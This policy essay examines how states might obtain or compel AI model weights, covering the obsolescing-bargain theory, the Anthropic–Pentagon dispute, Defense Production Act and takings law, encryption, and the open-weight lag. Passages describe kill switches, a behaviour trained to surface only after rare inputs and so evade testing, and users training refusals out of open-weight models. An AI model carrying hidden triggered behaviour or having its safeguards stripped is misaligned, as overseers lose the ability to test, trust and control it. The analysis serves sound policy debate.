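# Model weights as a copyable, fast-depreciating asset in bargaining between AI companies and states

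## What are model weights, and why do they differ from a mine or a factory?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model acquires in training. A developer stores them in a file, and anyone with a usable copy of that file, suitable software and computer chips can run the model without the developer's consent. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, keep the weights of their best models secret and sell only the use of those models. Governments are among their customers, but unlike other customers, a government can also try to get the weights themselves by law, pressure or theft.

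Scholars of international business have studied bargaining between companies and states since the 1970s, mostly in the case of mines and oilfields. Model weights are easier to take than a mine, because a state can copy them and leave the company's own file untouched. But the copy loses much of its competitive value within months, as better models appear, and the state may have just offended the company that makes them.

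### Training and inference

A language model is a program that reads text and calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. It does this mainly by multiplying and adding, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. The training software runs the model on a passage of real text, compares its prediction with the word that came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Thousands of chips repeat this over trillions of words. In later stages, the developer uses much the same procedure with other signals, such as human ratings of answers or whether a piece of code passed its tests.

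When training ends, the developer fixes the weights and saves them. RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses "weights" to mean all the parameters a model learns in training, so a "trillion-parameter model" has a trillion weights. The expense is in producing them. *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), a law review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, says that building a leading system takes "years and billions of dollars". That money pays for chips, staff, data and failed experiments.

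Running the finished model is called inference. The software loads the weights into the chips' memory and passes the user's text through them to produce one piece of a word. It adds that piece to the text and passes the longer text through again. The weights don't change, so one file can serve a single user or, with enough chips, many millions. Nobel and colleagues distinguish the training code, which governs how a model learns from data, from the inference code, which defines how the program arranges the weights and turns an input into an output. A state that takes a copy needs the weights file and the inference code to run the model. It needs the training code and training data only if it wants to build the next model itself.

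RAND defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. That standard changes over time, so a model that led the field last year is no longer at the frontier, even though its weights haven't changed and it may answer every question exactly as it did then.

### How large the file is

The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one takes. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A byte is eight bits, so a line that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second can transfer the file in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

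These figures are realistic for published models. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* (2026), the chipmaker's page for a compressed version of a Chinese model, lists one trillion parameters. Only 32 billion are active at a time, but the file must contain all of them. The model's maker, the Beijing company Moonshot AI, released a successor in July 2026, and its *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), a blog post from the day of the release, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That is about four and a half bits per weight, since developers can round the weights to save space. The download would take about 21 minutes on the 10-gigabit line and about three and a half hours on a one-gigabit line.

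Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download and run it. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that users can also modify it and deploy it on their own machines. A secret model of the same size would transfer over a network just as fast. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a paper on AI and state power, says that weights, unlike nuclear capability, can spread across the world within hours.

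Running a copied model takes more equipment than copying it. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* is a version of the model compressed to roughly two and a half bits per weight, or about 875 gigabytes. Its page describes a run on eight NVIDIA H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Together they hold 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough for the compressed version but not for the original download. The settings allow at most 128 requests at once, which a research office could manage with. An army or a tax authority would need many such machines, but it could buy or rent them and would still avoid the cost of training.

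Companies with closed models try to keep outsiders from getting copies of the weights. In an October 2023 post quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI stated that it distributed the weights of its unreleased models outside the company only to its partner Microsoft. Everyone else sends requests to the company's servers through a programming interface and receives answers. The difference matters greatly in bargaining because a company can cut off a customer's access immediately but can't switch off a copy that runs on someone else's chips.

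### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

Analysis of how states capture companies' assets usually starts with Raymond Vernon, a Harvard scholar of multinational companies. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), he described what became known as the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out its logic. Before it invests, a foreign company is in a strong position because it can take its money to several countries and has skills the host country lacks, so the host offers good terms. Once the company has built something it cannot move, the host can treat the investment as a hostage. The government's demands then grow, from higher taxes up to expropriation.

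A hypothetical copper mine costs $1 billion to build and then earns $200 million a year above its running costs for 20 years. Ignoring interest, the company can accept a tax of up to $150 million a year before construction, because it needs the other $50 million a year to recover the billion. If the government asks for more, the company goes elsewhere. Once the mine is built, the company can't get the billion back by leaving, so it does better to keep digging at any tax below $200 million a year. The government can then break a promise to tax only $150 million and collect up to $50 million a year more. It could also seize the mine and keep the full $200 million a year, if it can run the mine as well as the company did.

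This tends to get worse for the company over time. Eden and colleagues note that a government grows less content with the original terms if the mine turns out far more profitable than expected and the profits flow abroad. Meanwhile, local firms learn the trade and become possible replacements. Vernon later described host governments as asking, "What have you done for me lately?", a line quoted in *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000), a review of his books.

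Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971. Eden and colleagues, citing a study by Theodore Moran, describe what happened to two American companies. Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, and it recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda, which had no allies in the country, got no compensation. So even with an asset as immovable as a copper mine, the outcome depended partly on the consequences the company could impose on the state for taking it.

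Chile was also unusual. Smith and Wells (1975) observed that the famous nationalisations of those years were not typical of mineral agreements in developing countries, most of which continued under contract. Vernon's thesis held up even less well outside natural resources. Research by Stephen Kobrin, cited by Eden and colleagues, suggests that the bargain did not obsolesce in manufacturing, especially in high technology. A factory is usually a smaller and more mobile investment than a mine, and the knowledge behind it is harder to copy. A company that keeps bringing in new technology also keeps the host dependent on it. A state can therefore turn against an investor, as Vernon predicted, only when it no longer needs what the investor would bring next.

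Applying this to AI requires one more adjustment, because Vernon wrote about foreign investors, whereas an American AI company bargains first with its own government. Eden sees a step in that direction in Vernon's last book, from 1998, which describes the governments of rich countries making similar demands of the multinationals operating there.

### Where weights differ from the mine

Weights and mines both have sunk costs. A company that has spent a billion dollars on training cannot get the money back by deleting the file, and it would rather sell access at a low price than sell nothing. A government that buys enough can exploit this, much as it can with a mine.

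Model weights stop resembling a mine when the state takes them. A company whose mine is seized no longer has the copper, but a company whose weights are copied still has a working model and all its other customers. It does lose whatever the state would have paid, as well as control over what the copy does and who else gets it. If the state's copy leaks to a competitor, that could cost the company far more than the lost contract. A copy is also hard to give back. Everyone could have seen Chile return a mine, but a state that deletes a file cannot easily prove that it kept no other copy.

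Model weights can also lose their value faster than a mine. A government that seizes a copper mine can expect decades of output, although the price of copper will move. A weights file does not wear out either, but its value to a holder depends on its edge, which is the extra value it provides over the best alternative the holder could use. If a free model can do the same work, the edge is zero, however much the original cost to train. Nobel and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average, which gives a first idea of how quickly an edge can disappear.

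Mines and model weights also differ in what the former owner can still offer the state after a nationalisation. The state may miss a mining company's engineers or its access to foreign buyers, but it has the ore body. The most important thing an AI company still has to offer is a model that does not exist yet. The weights are the result of the company's methods but do not contain a description of them. A later RAND report calls these methods algorithmic insights, treats them as an asset separate from the weights, and notes that they are spread through an organisation. In this respect an AI company resembles Kobrin's high-technology manufacturers more than it resembles Anaconda. But it is in a weaker position than those manufacturers, whose knowledge was hard to copy in any form, because its existing product is easy to copy and only its ability to make the next one is hard to copy.

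### What "seizing a model" can mean

When people talk about a government "seizing" an AI model, they can mean quite different acts, some of which are more like seizing a mine than others.

Taking a copy means obtaining usable weights while the company keeps its own. A state could do this through a court order, a threat or a burglary, and the legal routes differ from country to country. The state gets the current model but not later ones.

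A state can take control of the company, as Chile did with its copper mines. It then gets the weights, the chips, the training code and the authority to decide what the staff work on. In principle it also gets the next model, which it would not get from a copy of the current weights. But it cannot nationalise the people who know how to build that model, and they may resign.

A government can also forbid the company to sell its model, either to everyone or to certain buyers. This gives the government the power to hurt the company, but doesn't give it the model. Because models lose their value quickly, one that is kept off the market for six months may return to face better competitors, whereas a mine that stands idle for that long still has its ore.

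*The End of the Foundation Model Era* makes the strong claim that states have brought every dual-use (civilian and military) technology that changes the balance of power under their authority in matters of national security. On this account, governments want control over a technology's strategic uses, which they can get without owning the underlying science. Such a government might have little use for a copy of a model's weights and prefer to give the company orders.

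When a state wants a copy of a model's weights, whether taking one is worthwhile depends on how soon it needs the model and whether it can still get later ones. Copying the weights costs almost nothing and takes minutes, the company stays in business, and the state does not have to run it. But the model will soon be ordinary, and the company will have a reason to refuse the state the next one. Taking the copy is a bad deal if the state loses access to the following three models because of it. The copy may still be well worth taking if the state needs the model for the next six months, or if it can come back and take the next model too.

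## How could a government obtain a copy from a company under its own law, and what would it hold?

The simplest way for a government to get a copy of a model is to pay the company to install one on a government network, as the United States has done with Anthropic and OpenAI. American law also lets the president force some sales for national defence, and the Constitution allows the government to take private property if it pays the owner. The legal questions become difficult when a government wants to use a model for a purpose the company refuses to sell it for.

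### Copies delivered by contract

Customers usually send requests to the company's servers, but this does not work for secret material. Classified networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet, so someone has to carry the model in and run it there.

Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks and in the National Laboratories, and the first to supply custom models to national security customers. Military and intelligence staff used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. A contractor, rather than the Pentagon, managed the air-gapped system that ran the model, according to AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic Nearly Aligned Court Filing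 Reveals*. The contractor was Amazon Web Services, so the copy was held by a company with obligations to both Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Under an agreement with OpenAI, Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, put one of the company's models on its own supercomputer, Venado, which it shares with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that the company would work with Microsoft to install one of its "o-series" reasoning models there. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of its o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), a Vox article quoted at length on the blog page *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

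On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3, which the laboratory called OpenAI's latest reasoning model. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. o3 had stopped being OpenAI's leading product about three months after the briefcases arrived, but the laboratory's scientists still wanted it. Grider, whom Keating interviewed, described overwhelming demand and was surprised at how fast people came to depend on the tool. When Keating wrote in April 2026, the laboratory hoped the tool would help maintain the nuclear arsenal.

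A contract can limit how a government uses the file even when the file is on a government network. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, and Anthropic refused.

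### Who controls a model on a military network?

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's services, with six months to phase them out. Hegseth then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation the government normally reserves for foreign firms. Anthropic sued in two courts, where both sides had to describe what the company could do to a copy already in place.

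The Pentagon's lawyers argued in a March filing that Anthropic could "attempt to disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during combat operations if it felt that the military was crossing its red lines. The Washington Examiner quoted the filing in *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

Anthropic answered with a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who had set up the team that supplies Claude to national security customers. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes him as stating that the company had no back door or remote "kill switch". He said its staff could not log into a military system to change or disable a model, or see what military users typed. He also said Anthropic could supply an update only if the government and the cloud provider both approved it.

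The company repeated this in April in its opening brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, as Miller and Swift (2026) reported in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*. It also said in the brief that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*.

Each side had a legal interest in its account, but the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Ramasamy's is a good answer to the fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off mid-operation, because a company cannot send commands to a machine it has no connection to. It is a weaker answer to the fear that Anthropic would alter the model beforehand, because Anthropic trains every new version and could in principle train in a behaviour that the Pentagon would not want. Testing would catch an obvious change but might miss a behaviour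 that appears only after some rare input, since testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. The Pentagon could protect itself by refusing updates and keeping the version it had already examined, but that version would fall further behind newer models every month.

If Ramasamy's account is right, once Anthropic had delivered the model, it could not cut the military off from the installed version or check whether users were respecting the two prohibitions. It could rely only on the contract, the contractor and whatever refusals it had trained into the weights, though it could still withhold later models.

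### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

Three days before the president's order, Hegseth met Amodei and threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Congress passed this law in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. The original version included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. So the president cannot use the Act to seize a copy of the weights, and must instead order the company to do business with the government.

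Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes the powers that remain in Title I of the Act. The government often uses the power to set priorities, which moves its order to the front of the queue for a product the company already sells. Applied to Claude, this would mean faster service on the usual terms. Title I also allows the president to make a company accept a contract, and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but has barely used it since, as the law professor and former military appeals judge James Baker has documented. Courts have therefore had few chances to decide how far the power goes.

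The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs in another way without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. A lawyer for an AI company could argue that a file anyone can duplicate in minutes is not scarce. The government could reply that very few companies can make a frontier model, and that the chips to run one are scarce.

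Rozenshtein mainly argues that the strength of the government's case depends on what it demands. It might want Claude with the same weights but without the contractual limits on use. The government would then say it was ordering an existing product on different terms, and the Act's broad language about conditions would help it. Anthropic would say that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Under the regulations, a company may turn down a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

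The government might instead demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the refusals built into the weights. This looks much more like an order for a new product. Some agencies believe they can make companies accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make, but Baker argues that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly and did not. The regulations partly support Baker, since by default a company may reject an order for an item it does not supply. Courts have also become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers from ambiguous laws, and the Supreme Court used that reasoning to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology.

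Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests, ruling that Congress had chosen not to give the FBI the authority it sought. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a law about court procedure, so the government would have a stronger case under a statute written to compel production. A company could also object on free speech grounds. The Supreme Court has not settled whether choices about how to train a model are a form of expression, but if they are, an order to remove the model's limits on surveillance would force the company to express values it rejects.

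A demand for the weights file would fall between these cases. The file already exists, so nobody would have to develop anything, but Anthropic sells access to Claude and does not sell the file. The government might have more success ordering the cloud contractor to hand over its copy. The Act protects firms from liability for obeying an order made under it, so the contractor could probably comply without owing Anthropic damages.

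A government that obtained the plain weights could also avoid the hardest legal question, which is whether a judge would let it force Anthropic's researchers to retrain Claude. Its own engineers could do the retraining instead. Users of open-weight models routinely train refusals out of them, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. The government's version might be less reliable than one made by Anthropic's staff.

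### Why the next model is harder to compel

An order for a model that does not exist yet raises all the legal problems of forced retraining, along with some practical ones. The company can reject the order under the regulation covering products it does not supply. The government also cannot specify precisely how capable the model must be, because even the developers do not know how well their next training run will turn out. If the company delivered a mediocre model, a judge would have trouble telling whether it had underperformed on purpose or the training had gone badly. An order can also bind the company without stopping its researchers from resigning.

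This protection ends when the company finishes the model and starts selling it. The next Claude is then an existing product, and the government can again demand it on new terms. A patient state might therefore use the same legal argument against each model as it is released and never need to order one in advance. A company could keep its best model for internal use, where the government would find it harder to argue that the model was an existing product, but the company would lose the revenue from selling it.

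### A threat with an expiry date

Rozenshtein notes that a credible threat might have been enough to make Anthropic give way, without Hegseth having to win in court. Disobeying an order under the Act can lead to criminal penalties, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can be granted within days. In the meantime, the government would have the model on its own terms. If it also had the plain weights, a later victory for the company might be hard to enforce.

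Rozenshtein and Amodei both pointed out a weakness in the threat, because the Pentagon was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to its supply chain while also suggesting that it had to compel access to Claude because the model was so essential to national defence. Hegseth applied the label after Amodei refused to give way. Amodei had offered to keep Claude available for as long as the military needed while it moved to another supplier.

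The president's power to compel companies under the Defense Production Act lasts only while Congress keeps renewing the Act. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived it until 30 January 2026. It later extended the Act to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The latest extension, to 11 December 2026, is in section 2004 of a stopgap spending law printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The president signed that law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In the first week of December 2026, the Act was still in force but due to expire within days.

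Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a law firm's note, explains that during a lapse agencies cannot issue new priority contracts or add priority ratings to ordinary ones, but contractors must still carry out the priority contracts they already have. A company that expects another lapse therefore has a reason to stall, and the government has a reason to issue its order beforehand.

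Congress may also narrow the power. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. The bill would let the president use the Title I priority powers only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. As of August the Senate had no matching bill. The change might not protect AI companies much, since presidents often declare national emergencies and Congress rarely ends them.

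### What would the government have to pay?

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation", but it does not give the president power to seize anything. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act then included a power to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers had considered the procedure too slow. The Act no longer includes that power, so a president who wanted to seize weights outright would need to find another statute or ask Congress for one.

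If the seizure was lawful, the company's claim to payment would rest on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. The agency wanted to use the data when it considered competitors' applications, and to disclose some of it to the public. The Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause. A secret is valuable because its owner can keep others from using it, so the government can take it without removing anything from the owner's files. Secret model weights fit this reasoning well, since they are valuable to the company for the same reason.

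But Monsanto won only in part. The Court held that using or disclosing data submitted from 1972 to 1978 could be a taking, because the law then guaranteed confidentiality. It rejected the claim for data submitted after 1978, because by then companies knew from the law how the agency would use the data, and Monsanto had chosen to submit it in return for the right to sell pesticides.

A government that wants copies of models could set its terms early. If a law required every company that sells AI to the military to deposit its weights, a company that agreed to those terms would have a weak claim for compensation. A similar condition on selling AI to the general public would be less likely to defeat such a claim. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for the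 grower's property.

The amount of compensation is harder to work out. Courts usually award the property's market value on the day of the taking, based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. That loss is hard to measure when the company keeps its own copy and stays in business. There is also no market for copies of secret frontier models, so a judge would have few sales to compare.

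Suppose that a model's lead over its rivals earns its maker $2 billion in the first three months after release, and that this amount halves each quarter after that. The lead is worth $4 billion on the day of release, $1 billion after six months and $250 million after a year. If the government takes a copy on release day and keeps it secure, the company loses only the fee the government would otherwise have paid, say $300 million. If the copy leaks to every competitor the next day, the company also loses almost all of the $4 billion. With a one-in-ten chance of such a leak, the expected loss is $700 million. If the government takes the copy six months later, the expected loss is $400 million, even if the fee has not fallen. None of these figures depends on what the company spent on training.

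The company's economists would argue that the risk of leaks is high and the model's lead will last, and the government's would argue the opposite. The government would have the model during the dispute. The Court also held in *Monsanto* that a company generally cannot get an injunction against a taking for a public purpose if it can sue for compensation afterwards. A compensation suit can take years, while a model's lead may last for months, so the government could use the copy for its whole useful life before a judge decided what it owed.

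### Seizing control of the company at a discount

A government could avoid some of this trouble by seizing shares, which have a market price. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026), Keith Porcaro asks how little it might have to pay. He starts with an imaginary company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them would cost about $200 million, but 51 per cent would cost $102 million and still give the government control of the board.

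Anthropic has separated control from ownership much more sharply. In the structure it described to investors before its stock market listing in November 2026, a trust holds a single "Class T" share that appoints a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders holds a single "Class F" share with 50.1 per cent of the votes. Neither share has any claim on Anthropic's profits. Porcaro argues that the government could seize just these two shares and run Anthropic, paying far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which it hoped to list.

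The other shareholders would still own their stock, and any claim they brought might be weak. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its stated purpose ahead of profit, and it had warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests.

Porcaro concedes that a court might be sceptical of such a novel manoeuvre and might rule that the president needed approval from Congress. The court would not set the price at zero, because control of Anthropic is worth something. Porcaro also expects shareholders to sue, perhaps arguing that the government had in effect taken their property too. They would have a better case if the government shut the business down than if it ran the company much as before. The market would react, and engineers might leave. Porcaro does not expect any of this to happen soon.

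The price is the weakest part of the argument, because a court could ask what a willing buyer would pay for those two shares. A buyer might pay an enormous sum for control of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Losing the engineers matters more for bargaining, since without them the government might not get the next model.

### What a copy lacks

A government that takes only the weights still needs chips and inference code to run them. Los Alamos already had Venado, a supercomputer with suitable NVIDIA chips. The code can be harder to get, because companies write much of it for their own models and do not publish it. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to help with the installation on Venado. If a company refused to help, the government's engineers would have to obtain or reconstruct the code, which could take weeks of the model's short useful life.

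The weights file also leaves out much of what people think of as the model. Separate programs let Claude or ChatGPT search documents, run code and use other software, and others screen requests for dangerous content. A military user might prefer to go without the screening but would still want the other programs.

Even a perfectly installed copy stays as it was on the day the government took it. Its built-in knowledge ends where its training data ended, although users can give it newer documents. When someone finds a flaw, the company fixes its own version but has no obligation to send the government the fix. The government could train the copy further on its own material, for example for weapons research, but to build a successor it would need the original training data and code, far more computing power, and a team that knows which experiments are worth trying.

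### Encryption and confidential computing

A company can also encrypt the weights before delivering them. Without the secret key, the file is useless, and even a government has no practical way to decrypt it if it is well encrypted. Armed guards at Los Alamos protected the briefcases on the road, and encryption would protect the contents even if somebody stole them.

Ordinary encryption does not protect the weights while the model is running. Chips cannot compute on encrypted weights at a useful speed, so the software must decrypt them first, and whoever controls the machine can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot inspect, and encrypts data that leaves it. Before the company releases the decryption key, the chip sends the company a report of which software is running,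 with a signature that depends on a secret the manufacturer built into the chip. If the report shows the approved software, the company's server sends the key directly into the protected area. The customer can then use the model without seeing the weights, and a copy of the encrypted file will not run on any other machine.

Encrypting the weights so that only a protected processor can read them works better against a thief or a dishonest contractor than against the company's own government. A government with the machine in its own building can attach equipment to it and take as long as it likes, and academic researchers have extracted secrets from protected processors this way. The government can also go to court, because a judge who can order a company to hand over the weights can presumably order it to hand over the key.

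Military customers have a further reason to object. An air-gapped machine cannot contact the company's server, so the key has to be somewhere on the classified network, where the government or its contractor can get at it. The company could instead issue a key that expires every month and deliver each new one by hand. The model would then stop working if the company withheld the next key, which would give the company real control over the copy. But the Pentagon said it feared this kind of kill switch, and Anthropic told the courts it did not have one.

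## How quickly does a copied model lose its value?

How long a copied model stays valuable depends on what the government wants it for.

### Rank, ability and advantage

A model's commercial rank, meaning its position among the products customers could buy, falls as soon as a competitor releases something better. The maker may then lose customers or have to cut its price. This matters little to a state that doesn't plan to sell the model.

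A model's absolute ability, meaning what it can do, stays the same. A copy that can translate intercepted messages this year will translate them just as well in ten years. But once anyone can download a free model that translates equally well, the copy no longer gives its holder an advantage.

A state may also want a model to gain an advantage over an enemy. A model that finds flaws in software helps a state break into an enemy's networks until the enemy repairs those flaws or gets an equally good model to defend itself. The benefit can last much longer than that, since the state keeps any documents it stole. If the enemy already has an equally good model, the state may never gain an advantage.

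### GPT-5's four months as OpenAI's leading model

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-documented case of a model losing its commercial rank. In *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho estimated what GPT-5 earned before OpenAI replaced it. They counted that period as 127 days, from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 to the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

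OpenAI does not publish revenue for each model, so the study counts everything the company sold in that period, including access to older models. Monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. If it grew at a steady rate in between, it averaged about $1.5 billion a month, or $6 billion over the four months. The computing needed to serve users, including the many who pay nothing, cost about $4 billion. That left a gross profit of $2 billion, and staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of it.

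The study then compares the $2 billion with the cost of developing GPT-5. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $5 billion in the four months between the releases of o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. If GPT-5 cost that $5 billion to develop, it earned back less than half of that before OpenAI replaced it.

The $5 billion is the least certain of these figures. Some of the research behind GPT-5 went into o1 and o3 before April, while some of the money spent from April to August paid for failed experiments or for work that will also help GPT-6. Sevilla and colleagues say R&D can't be divided cleanly between models, and they offer the calculation as an illustration. They also expect other models to last longer, partly because business customers switch less readily than consumers. They had to judge when GPT-5's tenure ended, too. They count GPT-5.1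 as part of GPT-5 but treat GPT-5.2 as a new model, because OpenAI had apparently built it on a new architecture.

A state with a copy of GPT-5 would have noticed no difference on 12 December. The copy would have lost its advantage only once the state could get an equally good model for free, which took about twice as long.

### How Epoch AI turns scores into months

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no natural unit, so scores are easiest to read by comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.

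Epoch AI measures the lag of open-weight models by taking the best one available on a given day and finding the last date on which the best closed model was no better. The lag averaged four months across all days from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The first closed model to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and was released on 18 November 2025, so on the raw scores Kimi was five months behind. But the scores are estimates, and a two-point difference may be due to chance, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. If the open model beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, Epoch AI treats it as having caught up.

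This rule can change the estimated lag a great deal. If Kimi K2.6 counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2, then no closed model was clearly better than it until OpenAI released a stronger one on 5 February 2026, and its lag falls from five months to two and a half. The average lag over the whole period would have been six months instead of four if Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher score.

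Epoch AI also measured the gap in points, which averaged 8 (90 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 11). In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At that rate, 8 points of progress takes almost seven months, which seems to contradict the measured lag of four months.

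Much of the difference comes from the rule about ties, which shortens the lag in months but doesn't change the gap in points. The frontier also moves in jumps. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap between Kimi and the best closed model grew from 6.1 points to 7.8. At the average rate of progress, that increase would take six weeks, but Kimi's lag had grown by only three days. The 8 and the 14 also come from different versions of the index. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new test results come in, and GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose by more than two points between May and September.

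A particular model's lead can be longer or shorter than the average lag. On Epoch AI's September scores, the first open-weight model to outscore o3 came out nine months after o3. GPT-5 kept its lead over open-weight models for eight months, and GPT-5.2 Pro for about seven. These leads are longer than the four-month average mainly because they are based on raw scores, with a near miss not counted as a match.

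### How far behind are free models now?

The lag has not changed much. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it had averaged three months since the start of 2023, and its figure for early 2026 was four months.

The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), an AI researcher's blog post of 3 December. It compares raw scores on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On that date, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Any single figure therefore depends partly on whether the measurement came just before or just after a major release.

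The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American military laboratory might refuse to run a Chinese model on a classified network, however good the model is. The free alternative to the laboratory's copied model would then be about six months behind instead of three.

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. This lag is longer than the one for open-weight models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, partly because American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama series, shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. Epoch AI also used a different method here, treating two models as equal only if they scored within one point of each other. And the average includes the long period before a Chinese model surpassed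 GPT-4 in May 2024.

The lag also varies with the type of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, on which open-weight models were about seven months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of task, in hours of human work, that an AI agent completes half the time. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). Mozilla promotes open-source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

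Mozilla adds that either kind of model is good enough for tasks of under eight hours. If a government ministry wants to summarise documents and answer letters, a copy of the best closed model may have almost no edge over a free model, even on the day the ministry gets it. The edge is largest for work that is still too hard for free models, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software.

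### Cyber operations

Epoch AI built a separate cyber index from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can construct exploits (attacks that use a flaw in software). The best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That puts it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, at 157 and GPT-5.5, released in April, at 162. The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, derived the estimate of the lag from this comparison. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

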